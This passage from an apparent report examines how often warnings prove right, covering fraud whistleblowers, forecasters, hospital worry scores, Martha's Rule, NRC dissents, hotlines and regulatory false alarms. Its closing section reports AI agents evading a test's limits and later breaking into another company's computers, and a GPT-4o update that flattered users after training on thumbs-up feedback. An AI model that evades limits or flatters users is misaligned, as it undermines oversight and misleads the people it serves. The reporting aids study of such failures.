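Lamore and Culp both pointed to the money Markopolos might make, but in Madoff's case that was a poor reason to doubt him. Markopolos had asked about a reward in 2001, but according to the message Lamore was commenting on, the SEC's reward scheme covered only insider-trading cases. It might have paid for proof of front-running, which Markopolos thought only slightly possible, but not for proof of a Ponzi scheme. He said so openly in his 2005 submission, in a passage quoted by Skinner (2008). He therefore had more financial reason to allege front-running than the Ponzi scheme he was alleging.

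Someone seeking a bounty usually collects only if investigators confirm the fraud, while a short seller can profit as soon as other investors believe the accusation, even if it later turns out to be wrong. That is a reason to be more sceptical of the GE report. But short sellers also have a reason to be accurate, because they lose money if the price recovers before they close their position, and their profits pay for research that few others would fund. A motive may explain why someone exaggerated a figure, but readers still have to check whether they did.

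### Why one famous success is a poor guide

Fortune presented the GE dispute as a choice between Markopolos, who had exposed Madoff, and the company's prestigious board. His success with Madoff made his GE report worth reading but was only weak evidence that it was correct.

Management researchers Jerker Denrell and Christina Fang examined this problem in *Predicting the Next Big Thing*, using a mathematical model of forecasting, two laboratory experiments, and economists' forecasts published in the Wall Street Journal. Those forecasts covered interest rates and inflation each quarter for three years, according to Warwick Business School. Forecasters who correctly called extreme outcomes tended to be less accurate overall, and those closest to conventional opinion were the most accurate. In *"Experts" Who Beat the Odds Are Probably Just Lucky*, Denrell (2013) added that people who made one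 or two spectacular calls became known as sages, although they were wrong more often than right.

A critic at Daily Speculations objected that the data covered only mid-2002 to mid-2005. Three years of quarterly forecasts is a short record, especially for rare events. But the experiments showed the same pattern, and the statistical explanation for it doesn't depend on those years.

People who overreact to evidence make more extreme predictions, so they have more chances to get one right. Suppose there are 100 forecasters. Ninety are cautious and warn of a crash before 10% of real crashes and in 1% of other quarters. Ten are reckless and warn half the time, at random. When a crash comes, 9 cautious forecasters and 5 reckless ones will have predicted it on average. The reckless are a tenth of all forecasters but more than a third of those who predicted the crash.

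| Forecasters | Warnings over the next 100 quarters | Correct | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 | about 630 | 70 | 11% |
| The 14 who predicted the crash | about 263 | 17 | 6% |

In this example, someone who listened only to forecasters with a famous success would hear a worse set of warnings than someone who listened to everyone. The effect would be smaller, or might disappear, if there were fewer reckless forecasters.

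A complete track record is much more useful. About 34% of the cautious forecasters' warnings are correct, compared with 5% of the reckless ones'. The number of warnings alone would separate the two groups, since a reckless forecaster gives 50 in those 25 years and a cautious one gives one or two. The record should cover similar questions, and someone other than the forecaster should keep and score it. Graham's list of five drugs comes closer to this than Markopolos's success with Madoff, because Graham named all five at once and the misses count too.

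Markopolos had no such record for accounting fraud. He claimed that his suspicions had always proved right but listed no cases. His years of experience with strategies like the one Madoff described gave him an advantage in that case, but much less of that experience applied to forecasting the cost of nursing care.

The economists in Denrell and Fang's study had to make a forecast every quarter, whereas people who warn of fraud choose when to speak. Someone who has made one accusation in 20 years and been right is therefore more credible than the study alone might suggest. But to know that this was the person's only accusation, a manager needs a record of all of them, including any that have been forgotten.

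### What Richard Bowen could measure at Citigroup

Markopolos had to infer from published returns and options data that Madoff wasn't trading. Neither he nor Madoff's investors could see the Depository Trust Company records that would have proved it. An insider at Madoff's firm could have compared clients' statements with the shares the firm held, and an insider at GE could have examined policyholders' claims and the assumptions behind the reserves.

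Bowen had that kind of access at Citigroup, where he was a senior executive in charge of checking home loans. One part of the bank bought about $50 billion of mortgages a year from other lenders without first reviewing each loan. Bowen's staff then examined a small sample of the files, according to his testimony quoted in *Richard Bowen, Citi's whistleblower on 60 Minutes, gave testimony to FCIC* (2011).

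In mid-2006 he found that more than 60% of the loans were defective, and in 2007 the figure passed 80%. According to The American Prospect, a defective loan either broke Citigroup's lending standards or lacked some required documents. The small sample mattered little with rates this high. If his staff had checked only 100 randomly chosen files and found 60 defective, the true rate would probably have been between 50% and 70%.

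Bowen sent managers weekly messages about the problem. On 3 November 2007 he emailed Robert Rubin, a former US Treasury secretary who was then a leader of the bank, and three other senior executives. Bowen (2010) recounted in *Testimony of Richard M. Bowen, III* that he had warned them of "significant but possibly unrecognized financial losses" and asked for an investigation by people outside the consumer lending group.

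Bowen testified that the bank continued to buy and sell defective loans through 2007. It later reassigned him. Columbia Journalism Review reported that an executive had been overturning decisions by Bowen's underwriters to reject loans. Bowen also told the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission that managers had knowingly lowered their standards earlier. They had decided to "hold our nose and start buying the stated product", meaning loans to people who stated their income without proving it, according to New Economic Perspectives' *How FCIC Spurned Its One Chance at Greatness* (2015).

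A Bloomberg column quoted by NFOIC concluded that the executives "did next to nothing" about the email. But CBS News reported that Bowen said at the hearing he did not know whether any of them had acted.

EdgeProp reports that Citigroup later took more than $100 billion in credit losses and writedowns, which other executives blamed on unexpected economic events. Bowen's sample doesn't show how much of that came from the loans he had checked. Borrowers with missing documents may still repay, and those with perfect paperwork may default when house prices fall. His figures are strong evidence that the bank was breaking its own rules on a huge scale, but weaker evidence of how much it would lose as a result.

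Bowen's claims were also easy to test. Rubin and his colleagues could have given the same files to a second team and asked it to count the defects, without having to predict a financial crisis or decide whether Bowen was an alarmist.

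## Worried nurses and parents in hospitals

Richard Bowen could count the defective loans behind his warning, but nurses and parents often feel sure that a patient is getting worse without being able to say why. Hospitals are a good place to test how reliable such worry is, because staff can record nurses' and parents' concerns about thousands of patients and often learn within a day whether those patients got worse.

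### How often worried parents are right

From November 2020 to December 2022, staff at a large Melbourne hospital asked the parents or carers of sick children, "Are you worried your child is getting worse?" They asked in the emergency department and on the children's wards, before each measurement of the child's vital signs, such as heart rate and breathing rate. If the answer was yes, they checked that the worry was about the child's illness. Mills, Lin and colleagues published the results in The Lancet Child & Adolescent Health and summarised them in *When a parent is worried that their child is getting worse, listen!* (2025).

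*Are You Worried Your Child Is Getting Worse?*, an appraisal on the medical education site Don't Forget the Bubbles, reports that staff recorded at least one answer for 24,239 of the 73,845 eligible visits. A parent was worried at least once in 4,721 of those visits, or 19.5%. Of the children in these visits, 6.9% went to intensive care, compared with 1.8% of the others. The table shows roughly how many children went to intensive care in each group.

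| | Intensive care | No intensive care | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parent worried | 330 | 4,390 | 4,720 |
| Parent not worried | 350 | 19,170 | 19,520 |
| All | 680 | 23,560 | 24,240 |

The positive predictive value, or the share of alerts that were real, was 6.9%, so about one worried parent in 14 or 15 was right, if being right means the child needed intensive care. Parents had worried about some 330 of the 680 children who went to intensive care, so the sensitivity, or the share of real cases that the warning caught, was just under half.

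Parents whose children needed intensive care were about 2.6 times as likely to be worried as other parents. This likelihood ratio raises the estimated chance of intensive care from a base rate of 2.8% to 6.9% when a parent is worried. A parent's lack of worry was less informative, since 98.2% of children whose parents were not worried stayed out of intensive care, compared with 97.2% of all the children.

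Some of what worried the parents was also visible to staff. Before any adjustment, children with a worried parent had 4.04 times the odds of intensive care that other children had. After the researchers adjusted for age, vital signs, urgency on arrival and several other factors, the odds ratio was 1.72 (95% confidence interval 1.40 to 2.11). For a child who otherwise had a 2% chance of intensive care, a parent's worry would raise the estimate to about 3.4%. That is a modest increase, but larger than for any abnormal vital sign in the same analysis. *Caregiver Concern Can Be Key to Identifying Critical Illness in Hospitalized Children* (Gotkine, 2025) gives adjusted odds ratios of 1.26 for abnormal breathing and 1.12 for an abnormal heart rate.

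Parents sometimes gave early warning too. In 1,898 visits, a child had both a worried parent and an abnormal vital sign, and the worry came first in 19% of them, typically by about seven hours.

Only 4.7% of parents' nearly 190,000 answers were yes. Before the study, clinicians had feared that every parent would say yes, Mills said in Healthed's *Is a parent's instinct more powerful than objective metrics?* Don't Forget the Bubbles concluded that families were selective rather than alarmist. But staff asked about eight times per visit on average, and one parent in five said yes at least once.

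The staff who asked the question also acted on the answers, which could have distorted the results in either direction. A worried parent may have persuaded a doctor to move a child to intensive care, making the worry look more accurate. Early treatment may have kept other children out of intensive care, so that some warnings staff heeded were counted as false alarms. Staff also recorded no answer for two-thirds of eligible visits, and the researchers did not adjust for long-term illnesses, which can make parents more anxious and children more fragile.

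The study doesn't show that parents' concerns were also independently associated with death, although two of the researchers, Simon Craig and Erin Mills, told Don't Forget the Bubbles that they were. Only about ten of the children died, and the adjusted odds ratio was 1.02, with a confidence interval from 0.18 to 5.81.

### What nurses notice

*The fifth vital sign?* (Romero-Brufau, Gaines and colleagues, 2019) tested nurses' worry at the Mayo Clinic, an American hospital. Nurses on four wards scored their worry about each patient from 0 to 4 at the start of every shift and updated the score if their worry changed. A score of 2 or more meant that the nurse thought the patient was deteriorating. The researchers collected scores for 31,159 patient-shifts (one patient for one shift).

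They then looked at 492 occasions when a nurse had given a score of 3 or 4, or had given a 2 and asked a doctor or other clinician to come to the bedside. Three reviewers who had not treated the patient read the records without seeing the score. In 380 cases (77%), at least two agreed that the patient had been deteriorating and should have had a bedside assessment.

If a warning counts as right only when the patient goes to intensive care within 24 hours, the same nurses were nearly always wrong. The chance of a transfer in that time was 2.6% after a score of 3 or 4, and 5.8% after a 4. The likelihood ratios were very high, at 17.8 and 40.4, but only 0.15% of patients on these wards went to intensive care on an average day, so most patients with high scores never went there. Many of them were getting worse but recovered on the ward. Anyone who reports how often warnings are right therefore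 has to say what they counted as right.

These ratios don't show that nurses are better judges than parents. The nurses scored every patient on the ward, including many who were obviously stable, while the Melbourne parents had already been worried enough to bring their children to hospital.

The 77% figure has weaknesses too. The reviewers could see what had happened to each patient afterwards, so hindsight may have influenced them. They also examined only patients a nurse had flagged, so their review gives a positive predictive value but no sensitivity. Nobody searched the other records for patients who had deteriorated and recovered without anyone noticing.

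Reviewers confirmed 79% of the cases flagged by nurses with more than a year's experience, and 68% of those flagged by newer nurses. Romero-Brufau and colleagues noted that nurses work in conditions that let people learn to recognise patterns, because they see similar cases repeatedly and soon find out what happened. The study could not separate this sort of intuition from conscious reasoning.

Worry that seems unexplained often has reasons behind it. *Nurses' worry or concern and early recognition of deteriorating patients* (Douw and colleagues, 2015) reviewed earlier research and found 37 signs and symptoms that made nurses worry, grouped under 10 indicators. Nurses often said they had worried before the vital signs changed. *Early Warning Scores to Support Continuous Wireless Vital Sign Monitoring* reports that a common reason for worry on surgical wards was that patients said they felt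 worse. Changes in a patient's alertness or behaviour are also reasons for worry. Parents tend to notice changes in behaviour, feeding or energy. Don't Forget the Bubbles gives the invented example of a feverish two-year-old whose readings are normal but who sits slumped in her mother's arms and avoids eye contact.

Douw and colleagues cautioned that nearly all this evidence was retrospective. A nurse whose patient has just collapsed may remember being more worried than she was. Researchers later had nurses fill in a checklist of such signs, the Dutch-Early-Nurse-Worry-Indicator-Score, before anyone knew the outcome. Romero-Brufau and colleagues report that the checklist improved on vital signs alone, although that study left out medical wards.

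A checklist also makes a worry easier for someone else to test, because a second nurse can see whether the patient has become confused since the morning but can't check a colleague's bad feeling.

### Martha's Rule

In 2021, 13-year-old Martha Mills died of sepsis in an English hospital after her family had repeatedly raised concerns. Her death led to Martha's Rule, a National Health Service (NHS) scheme that began collecting data in September 2024. Staff ask patients at least once a day whether they feel better or worse. Patients, families and staff can also request an urgent review by a different team if they think a patient is deteriorating and nobody is responding.

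NHS England's *Martha's Rule Programme March 2026* (2026) covers 13,481 calls made up to that month. The reviewing teams judged that about a third concerned acute deterioration, meaning the patient was rapidly getting worse.

| Who called | Calls | Acute deterioration | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Family or carer | 9,682 | 2,814 | 29% |
| Patient | 1,862 | 369 | 20% |
| Staff | 1,937 | 1,153 | 60% |
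| All | 13,481 | 4,336 | 32% |

The staff calls are small internal warnings, and the second team agrees that the patient is deteriorating in 60% of them. The caller's colleagues may have been too busy to respond or may not have noticed the problem, so the 60% doesn't measure how often staff are right when their colleagues have considered the problem and disagreed.

In 574 cases the patient moved to a different ward or hospital or went to a specialist. At least 200 of these transfers were to intensive care or a high-dependency unit, which is the next level of care down. Another 1,930 calls led to other changes in treatment, such as new medicines, scans or oxygen. In the remaining 1,832 cases of deterioration, the reviewing team gave advice but changed nothing.

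Many of the other 9,145 calls were about real problems of a different kind. More than a third were about clinical matters such as delayed tests, late medicines or the care of a long-term illness, and a similar number were about poor communication. Counting all of these as false alarms would make the callers look less reliable than they were.

Calls under Martha's Rule also identified patients whom the usual checks had missed. English hospitals combine a patient's vital signs into an early warning score, and a high score triggers a review. Between June 2025 and March 2026, staff recorded a score before 2,255 of the calls about deterioration, and in 81% of those cases the score was too low to trigger a review. More than two-thirds of those patients then had a transfer or a change of treatment. Some might have had the same care later anyway, once their scores rose or a doctor visited.

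The figures can't show the sensitivity of Martha's Rule, because they don't include patients who deteriorated without anyone calling. English hospitals admit about 1.5 million people a month, and in March 2026 the scheme received 1,180 calls. The Melbourne hospital could estimate sensitivity because its staff asked the question of parents who weren't worried as well as those who were.

Use of the scheme is growing quickly. Healthcare Today's *Martha's Rule to be rolled out to all A&Es* (2026) reported that calls had passed 19,000 by July 2026, with a record 1,678 that month. A six-month pilot in the emergency departments of seven NHS trusts produced only 69 calls, some of which led to urgent surgery or intensive care, and needed no extra clinical staff. The NHS plans to extend the scheme to every emergency department by March 2028.

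### Alarm fatigue

Hospital staff can also get too many warnings. In adult intensive care, machines sound about 820 alarms per patient per day, or one every 105 seconds, and more than 80% of them require no action, according to *Exploring alarm fatigue among clinical nurses through a human factors engineering framework*. Some of the alarms that require no action are still accurate. *Alarm-Related Workload in Default and Modified Alarm Settings* gives the example of a brief dip in a patient's oxygen level that the monitor measures correctly but that needs no treatment.

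Staff who hear too many alarms of this kind can develop alarm fatigue, which means they respond late, badly or not at all. *Improving the Safety, Effectiveness, and Efficiency of Clinical Alarm Systems* describes nurses ignoring alarms or switching them off when they shouldn't, and notes that American regulators and hospital inspectors have attributed deaths to alarm fatigue. The share of alarms that are false also seems to matter. *AF among Nurses Working in Neonatal and Paediatric Intensive Care Units* cites research in which fatigue increased as that share rose from 30% to 70%.

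Doctors had similar fears about giving families a number to call. The physician Chris Subbe wrote that colleagues expected trivial calls, including complaints about the tea. He pointed out that the Royal Berkshire Hospital in Reading had run such a service for years and had published data on its calls.

About 81% of Martha's Rule calls led to no recorded transfer or change of treatment for acute deterioration. By that measure they look little better than monitor alarms, but they are far less frequent. The average hospital site received five or six calls in March 2026, while the monitors around a single intensive care patient produce that many alarms in about ten minutes. A caller can also explain what has changed and answer questions.

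This evidence doesn't prove that people respond to human warnings as they should. At the Mayo Clinic, when a nurse's worry rose to the highest score during a shift, the nurse told the responsible clinician 98% of the time, but the clinician came to the bedside only 43% of the time. Some of these patients may have needed only a new prescription over the phone, so the gap is not clear evidence of fatigue.

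There are early signs that calls to Martha's Rule are becoming less accurate as they become more common. NHS England's *Over 10,000 calls to Martha's Rule in first 16 months* (2026) reported that 34% of calls up to December 2025 involved acute deterioration. Subtracting those figures from the cumulative totals to March 2026 gives about 26% for the first three months of the year, assuming NHS England hasn't revised the earlier data.

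An anonymous nurse who answers such calls wrote in Patient Safety Learning's *Martha's Rule* (2026) that a local version of the scheme had received five to ten calls a month for years, mostly from people who were genuinely worried about a patient. As more people heard of Martha's Rule, the service began to get more calls about complaints and waiting times. The nurse did not want to make calling harder, but asked for clearer explanations of what the line was for, other places to take complaints, and support for staff who handle difficult calls.

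### How far the hospital results apply elsewhere

Experienced nurses have seen thousands of patients and found out what happened to most of them. Space shuttle engineers had only 24 flights to learn from before Challenger, and expert testers who felt uneasy about a new OpenAI model in 2025 had seen far fewer launches than a nurse has seen patients. The Mayo Clinic's likelihood ratios are therefore little help in judging how much to trust a feeling that an engineer or a tester can't explain. Engineers and testers may still have useful intuitions about parts of their work that they see often and get quick feedback on, such as how a test normally runs.

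Large numbers also make it possible to measure how well people's worries predict harm. The Melbourne researchers had about 680 intensive care admissions and still couldn't tell whether worry predicted death. An organisation with one serious accident in a decade couldn't estimate a likelihood ratio for accidents even if it recorded every worry its staff had. It would have to measure something more common, such as whether a second team found a fault.

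Checking on a patient also takes very little time. If every worried parent in Melbourne had prompted a half-hour review, clinicians would have spent about seven hours for each child who went to intensive care. A hospital can easily justify that, even though only 6.9% of the warnings were right by this measure. A review also often shows whether the worry is justified, because a doctor can examine the patient, order a blood test and come back in an hour. NASA, by contrast, spent more than a year investigating Starliner's thrusters and still could not be sure why they had failed.

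Parents and nurses were usually asking only for someone to look at the patient again, whereas acting on the warnings about Challenger and Artemis II would have meant delaying a launch. The hospital figures are a good argument for taking a second look when a colleague is worried, but a much weaker one for cancelling a project because someone has a bad feeling about it.

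## How many formally reported concerns turn out to be right

Hospital staff often find out within a day whether a worried nurse was right. Organisations that log concerns about safety, fraud or misconduct rarely get such a clear answer, so they measure the share of concerns that an investigator substantiates. That share depends on what the investigator counts as right, and investigators often work for the organisation that a finding would embarrass.

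### How staff dissent at the US nuclear regulator

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses and inspects American nuclear plants. Employees who disagree with a draft document can file a non-concurrence before the agency settles its position. Once the position is official, they can file a differing professional opinion, or DPO. NRC (2023) sets out the DPO procedure in a directive that the agency revised in 2026:

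1. The employee discusses the disagreement with managers, unless special circumstances prevent it.
2. The employee submits a form describing the agency's position, the opposing view, the consequences of ignoring it and possible alternatives. The form also asks how urgent, complex and significant for safety the issue is, and whom the employee would like on the review panel.
3. A programme manager screens the form, aiming to finish within 10 business days. The manager turns away anonymous filings, matters still under review and old complaints with no significant new information, and may try to settle the dispute informally.
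4. A panel, normally of three people, reviews the case. One member comes from the employee's list, if there is one. The chair cannot be the employee's supervisor, and the panel should if possible exclude anyone who helped form the disputed position.
5. The panel has a target of 75 business days to report. The head of the office that issued the disputed document then makes the decision, and may reject the panel's conclusions.
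6. The employee can appeal to the agency's executive director, or to the commissioners if the office reports to them. They need not appoint a second panel, and their decision is final.

The panel should ignore the employee's qualifications and possible motives. This would rule out objections like that of SEC staff who thought Harry Markopolos wanted a reward.

The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, argues in *NRC's Decision Making* that employees can nominate only one of the panel's three or more members, so their sympathisers can't form a majority. But a panel mostly chosen by the employee would be no more independent. A bigger weakness is that the final decision belongs to the head of the office whose position the employee is challenging.

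### What the NRC's record shows

NRC (2014) reported that staff had filed 28 differing professional opinions (DPOs) since 2004. The agency had decided 24 of them, and an employee had withdrawn another. The agency did not report how many it had upheld, even in part. It surveyed only the 12 filers who still worked there, and nine answered. All nine said managers had heard their views, and seven said the process had added value to the final decision.

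The internal review *Differing Views Program Improvement Project* (Harrison, 2018) collected more than 400 concerns about the two procedures. The agency's tracking data confirmed the concerns about delays but could not be used to test the others, such as doubts about reviewers' objectivity.

Even a complete list of decisions would undercount the employees who were right. If a manager agrees with a DPO early on, the employee can withdraw it and the case closes without a panel. Harrison noted that nobody can measure how many disagreements staff settle before filing anything. In most cases that reach a formal decision, managers have already heard the argument and not accepted it.

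Some employees may also keep quiet. In 2000 the NRC's inspector general found a strong belief among staff that filing would harm their careers. In the survey the NRC reported in 2014, 18% worried about this and another 46% were unsure.

Panels have sometimes sided with the employee. NRC's *Columbia Generating Station White Finding DPO Panel Report* (2018) substantiated several objections to how inspectors had assessed a plant operator's response to an illegal shipment. A panel on the Cooper plant in Nebraska also backed an employee, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Obstruction of Injustice*. But that employee had complained that the NRC was too harsh because it penalised the plant for things that broke no federal rules. A substantiated DPO therefore doesn't always mean that someone correctly warned of a danger.

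In March 2026, the NRC cut its target for resolving a DPO from 135 business days to between 11 and 21, according to Nuclear News' *NRC rolls out changes to Differing Views Program* (2026). A new screening tool ranks each issue by its importance for safety. Mike King, the agency's executive director, said that many past cases had not been very significant for safety and that reviews would remain just as thorough. The NRC had tried the new approach on only two cases, both non-concurrences, so it is too early to know how well it works for DPOs.

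### Michael Peck's dissent over Diablo Canyon

Michael Peck was the NRC's senior resident inspector at Diablo Canyon, a nuclear plant on the Californian coast run by Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E). In 2011 PG&E reported that three nearby faults could shake the ground significantly harder than the earthquake in the plant's design basis, the conditions its safety equipment has to withstand. In his dissent, the NRC's *Differing Professional Opinion*, Peck argued that the agency's response broke its own rules and the terms of the plant's licence.

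New Times reported that he filed it on 19 July 2013. He wanted the plant shut until either PG&E proved that pipes and other equipment could take the higher stresses or the NRC approved exemptions.

Peck thought that operating the plant outside its design basis eroded the margin of safety, but he had identified no immediate safety problem, according to a summary in the Santa Barbara Independent's *Diablo’s Former Inspector Explains*. He was not predicting that an earthquake would wreck the plant. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Diablo Canyon* describes his two main objections. PG&E had not fully checked whether one of the faults, the Shoreline, could damage vital equipment, and its other checks relied on methods that the NRC did not accept.

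The panel disagreed with Peck, and the NRC rejected his appeal on 10 September 2014. The Santa Barbara Independent reported that the agency concluded the plant could withstand any shaking from the Shoreline fault and that there was "more than one appropriate evaluation method". New Times' *Solid Ground* reported that PG&E published its own reassuring study within an hour of the NRC's response.

Researchers have since revised their view of a different fault, the Hosgri, which is the main earthquake threat to the plant. Seitz, Johnson and colleagues (2024) reported in *Initial Review of the PG&E "Updated Seismic Assessment, February 2024"* that the plant's hazard model now assumed a higher slip rate, which is the speed at which the two sides of the fault move past each other. The state's reviewers favoured 2.6 millimetres a year, according to a document from the California Public Utilities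 Commission (2026). A higher slip rate usually means more earthquakes. But the Hosgri was not one of the three faults in Peck's dissent, and a higher hazard doesn't prove the plant couldn't withstand the shaking.

In a tally of formal decisions, Peck's dissent would count as rejected, but that doesn't make it a false alarm. A few years without a major earthquake are only weak evidence that the plant is safe, just as a single safe flight is only weak evidence that a spacecraft is safe.

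### Company hotlines

NAVEX's *Whistleblowing & Incident Management Benchmark Report 2026* covers 2.37 million reports that 4,052 organisations received in 2025 through hotlines, websites and other routes. In the median organisation, investigators substantiated 44% of allegations, down from 46% a year earlier.

A report counts as substantiated if investigators find it at least partly correct. These investigators usually answer to the organisation they are investigating. NAVEX leaves out cases that ended with insufficient information, which raises the rate. If investigators substantiated 35 of 100 allegations, rejected 45 and could not resolve 20, the published rate would be 44% rather than 35%.

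The rate also varied widely around the median. Even without the top and bottom tenths of organisations, it ranged from 8% to 83%. It also varied by subject.

| Type of report | Share anonymous | Share substantiated |
|---|---|---|
| Imminent threat to people, animals or property | 7% | 83% |
| Data privacy | 8% | 74% |
| Product quality and safety | 18% | 69% |
| Health and safety | 30% | 64% |
| Accounting and auditing | 29% | 46% |
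| Discrimination | 40% | 32% |
| Retaliation | 31% | 16% |

Investigators can check a privacy breach against computer records, but to confirm retaliation they often have to establish why a manager acted. They also have to make a finding against their own organisation's managers. The figures can't show how much each difficulty contributes to the 16% rate. Product quality and safety, the category closest to many of the warnings about spacecraft and medicines, made up less than 1% of all reports.

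### Why anonymous reports do worse

In the median organisation, investigators substantiated 50% of named reports and 34% of anonymous ones. Investigators can get answers from an anonymous author only if the author returns to the reporting system, which happened with 31% of anonymous reports in 2025. Some true anonymous reports probably go unsubstantiated because investigators can't find out which invoice was false or who else saw the incident.

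But NAVEX already excludes cases with insufficient information, so difficulty with follow-up can explain the gap only if investigators label some reports inaccurate when they were merely unable to check them. The share of anonymous reporters who returned to their reports rose from 26% to 31% in a year, and NAVEX noted a slight rise in substantiation. Still, the substantiation rate for anonymous reports has stayed at 33% or 34% since 2022, so better follow-up has not yet made much visible difference.

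Anonymous and named reports also tend to be about different subjects. Suppose an organisation receives 100 reports about data privacy and 100 about discrimination, with the rates in the table, and that anonymity makes no difference to accuracy within either subject. Of the 48 anonymous reports, 40 would be about discrimination, which investigators substantiate less often. They would substantiate about 39% of the anonymous reports and 57% of the named ones, a gap of 18 percentage points due entirely to the difference in subjects. These two subjects are an extreme pair, so the real effect is probably smaller.

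Anonymous reports make up 55% of the total in the median organisation. At NAVEX's rates, 100 reports would include about 19 correct anonymous ones and 22 or 23 correct named ones. This estimate is rough because it combines several medians, but it suggests that an organisation that ignored anonymous reports would miss nearly half of the correct ones.

### Independent research on hotlines

NAVEX sells hotline software, so it has an interest in showing that hotlines work. It treats a high substantiation rate as generally a sign of well-informed staff and effective investigations. A high rate could also mean that people stay silent unless they have proof, which would be dangerous if their unreported worries were about serious harm.

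In *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (2020), the accounting professors Stubben and Welch analysed nearly two million hotline reports from more than 1,000 American public companies. They worked independently of NAVEX but used its data, as Kyle Welch explained in NAVEX's *The Value of Whistleblowing and Hotline Reporting*. He also wrote that second-hand reports had proved more credible than people used to think, which is a reason not to dismiss someone just because they heard about a problem from a colleague.

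Stubben and Welch (2018) argued in *Internal Whistleblowing's Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements* that a company with more reports does not necessarily have more problems. Its managers may be trying harder to find problems before they lead to lawsuits. But well-run companies may both encourage reports and avoid lawsuits for other reasons, so a link between more reports and fewer lawsuits doesn't by itself prove that reports prevent lawsuits.

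The number of dissents at the NRC is equally hard to interpret. Staff filed 11 DPOs in 2017, up from four the year before, according to the NRC's *Response to Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) Request*. Harrison found that senior managers broadly agreed that such numbers could rise or fall for good or bad reasons.

### A search for false alarms in regulation

Hotline figures measure how often investigators confirm a report. Hansen and Tickner instead looked for warnings that had proved wrong. For *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a study for the European Environment Agency, they searched the literature and interviewed experts to find cases in which regulators had supposedly overreacted to a health or environmental risk. They found 88 alleged false alarms, most of them from a few sources.

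About a third turned out to involve real risks. In another third the evidence was still uncertain or disputed. Most of the rest were alarms that regulators had never acted on, cases where critics had considered only one of several dangers, or cases where reducing one risk might have increased another. Only four were true false positives:

- a 1971 decision to plant extra maize in case a crop disease returned;
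- a 1977 requirement for a warning label on the sweetener saccharin;
- the 1976 American vaccination campaign against swine flu;
- regulators' reluctance to allow food irradiation, which kills germs.

A case counted as a false positive only if regulators had acted to reduce the suspected risk and later evidence gave at least "high confidence", defined as 67% to 95%, that the risk was absent. A decision to do more research did not count as action.

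These conditions exclude some clear false alarms. In 1998 a study of 12 children suggested a link between autism and the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine. Large studies found no link, but vaccination rates fell in Britain. Hansen and Tickner left the case out because no regulator had stopped children from getting the vaccine.

They also counted acid rain as a real risk, although critics had said that it posed little or no threat to American forests, crops or lakes. A US government programme had found harm to some sensitive high-altitude forests but no known harm to most others. Someone who had predicted widespread destruction could still have raised a false alarm by exaggerating the danger.

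The result of 4 in 88, or about 5%, is therefore the share of alleged overreactions that met a strict definition of a false positive, not the share of warnings that are wrong. The share rises to about 12% if the total includes only the four false positives and the 29 or so real risks. Neither figure includes the many warnings that nobody ever claimed were false.

### What the four false alarms mean for precaution

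Hansen and Tickner concluded that the fear of false positives "is misplaced" and should not prevent justified precautions. *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health* (Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner, 2007) had reached much the same conclusion from the same 88 cases. In the later study, Hansen and Tickner added that some industries deliberately dispute evidence of harm and complain of over-regulation, which could help explain why so many supposed false alarms were not false.

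Critics of precaution say that unnecessary rules deprive people of economic, environmental and health benefits. One critic argued that fear of nuclear accidents had left the United States dependent on fossil fuels. Hansen and Tickner answered that high costs had also discouraged companies from building nuclear plants.

The evidence shows that people often call a warning false too early, but not that false positives are rarer than missed warnings. The agency's first report on the subject deliberately collected missed warnings, and its editors asked industry for examples of unnecessary precautions but received no suitable ones. Neither collection is a random sample of warnings.

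The swine flu campaign may have been justified even though the alarm was false. In 1976 a new flu virus infected 12 soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey and killed one. It resembled the virus behind the pandemic of 1918, and experts believed that every previous new strain had led to a major epidemic. The government set aside $135 million for vaccines. The 1968 pandemic had cost the country $3.9 billion, and if vaccination could have prevented half of a similar loss, a 7% chance of a pandemic would have been enough to justify the spending.

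No pandemic came, and the campaign caused some deaths, which raises that threshold. One government adviser had suggested making the vaccine but storing it until signs of danger were clearer. Other officials thought distribution would then take too long, but the advisory committee never properly discussed the idea at its meeting.

### Why the rates cannot be combined

| Channel or study | What it counts | Who judges | Result |
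|---|---|---|---|
| NRC dissents, 2004–2014 | Challenges to an official position | Head of the responsible office, after a panel review | 24 decisions, with no figure for how many the agency upheld |
| Company hotlines, 2025 | Allegations that were at least partly correct | Usually the organisation itself | 44% overall; 50% of named and 34% of anonymous reports |
| Alleged regulatory false alarms | Actions against a risk that was later found absent | Hansen and Tickner, from scientific reviews | 4 of 88 |

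An average of these figures would be meaningless because they measure different things. The hotline rate is the share of reports that proved correct, while the regulatory figure is the share of alleged mistakes that proved to be mistakes. The 60% figure for Martha's Rule is the share of hospital staff calls that concerned a patient who was rapidly getting worse.

The hotline figures are also a poor base rate for warnings at AI labs. Hotline allegations are often about something that has already happened, such as a theft or a privacy breach, so investigators can look for records and witnesses. A researcher who warns that a new model will cause harm after release is making a prediction. NRC dissents are a closer match because they involve technical disagreements between experts, but the table has no published success rate for them.

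Some warnings at AI labs resemble hotline reports. If an employee says that a team skipped a required safety test, an investigator can check whether the test took place. A lab might confirm such claims about as often as other companies confirm reports of broken rules. But proof of a skipped test would not show that the model was dangerous, just as a ruling for Peck on Diablo Canyon's licence would not have shown that the plant would fail in an earthquake.

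## Staff warnings that OpenAI overruled or missed, 2025 to 2026

Staff at OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, noticed signs of trouble before three harmful events in 2025 and 2026. In April 2025 some testers felt uneasy about a model that turned out to flatter its users. That June some employees wanted to tell the police about a user who later killed eight people. In May and June 2026 staff saw AI agents (programs that use a model to carry out long tasks on their own) evading the limits of a test, weeks before agents broke into another company's computers. These concerns came up during ordinary work. Company hotlines count the reports that proved wrong, but nobody counts mistaken concerns of this kind.

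### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI updated GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, every few months. In the last stage of training, a scoring system rates the model's answers, and training makes highly rated kinds of answer more likely. The April update added a rating based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback, and users sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. OpenAI wrote in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial by itself, had probably combined to weaken the rating that had kept flattery in check.

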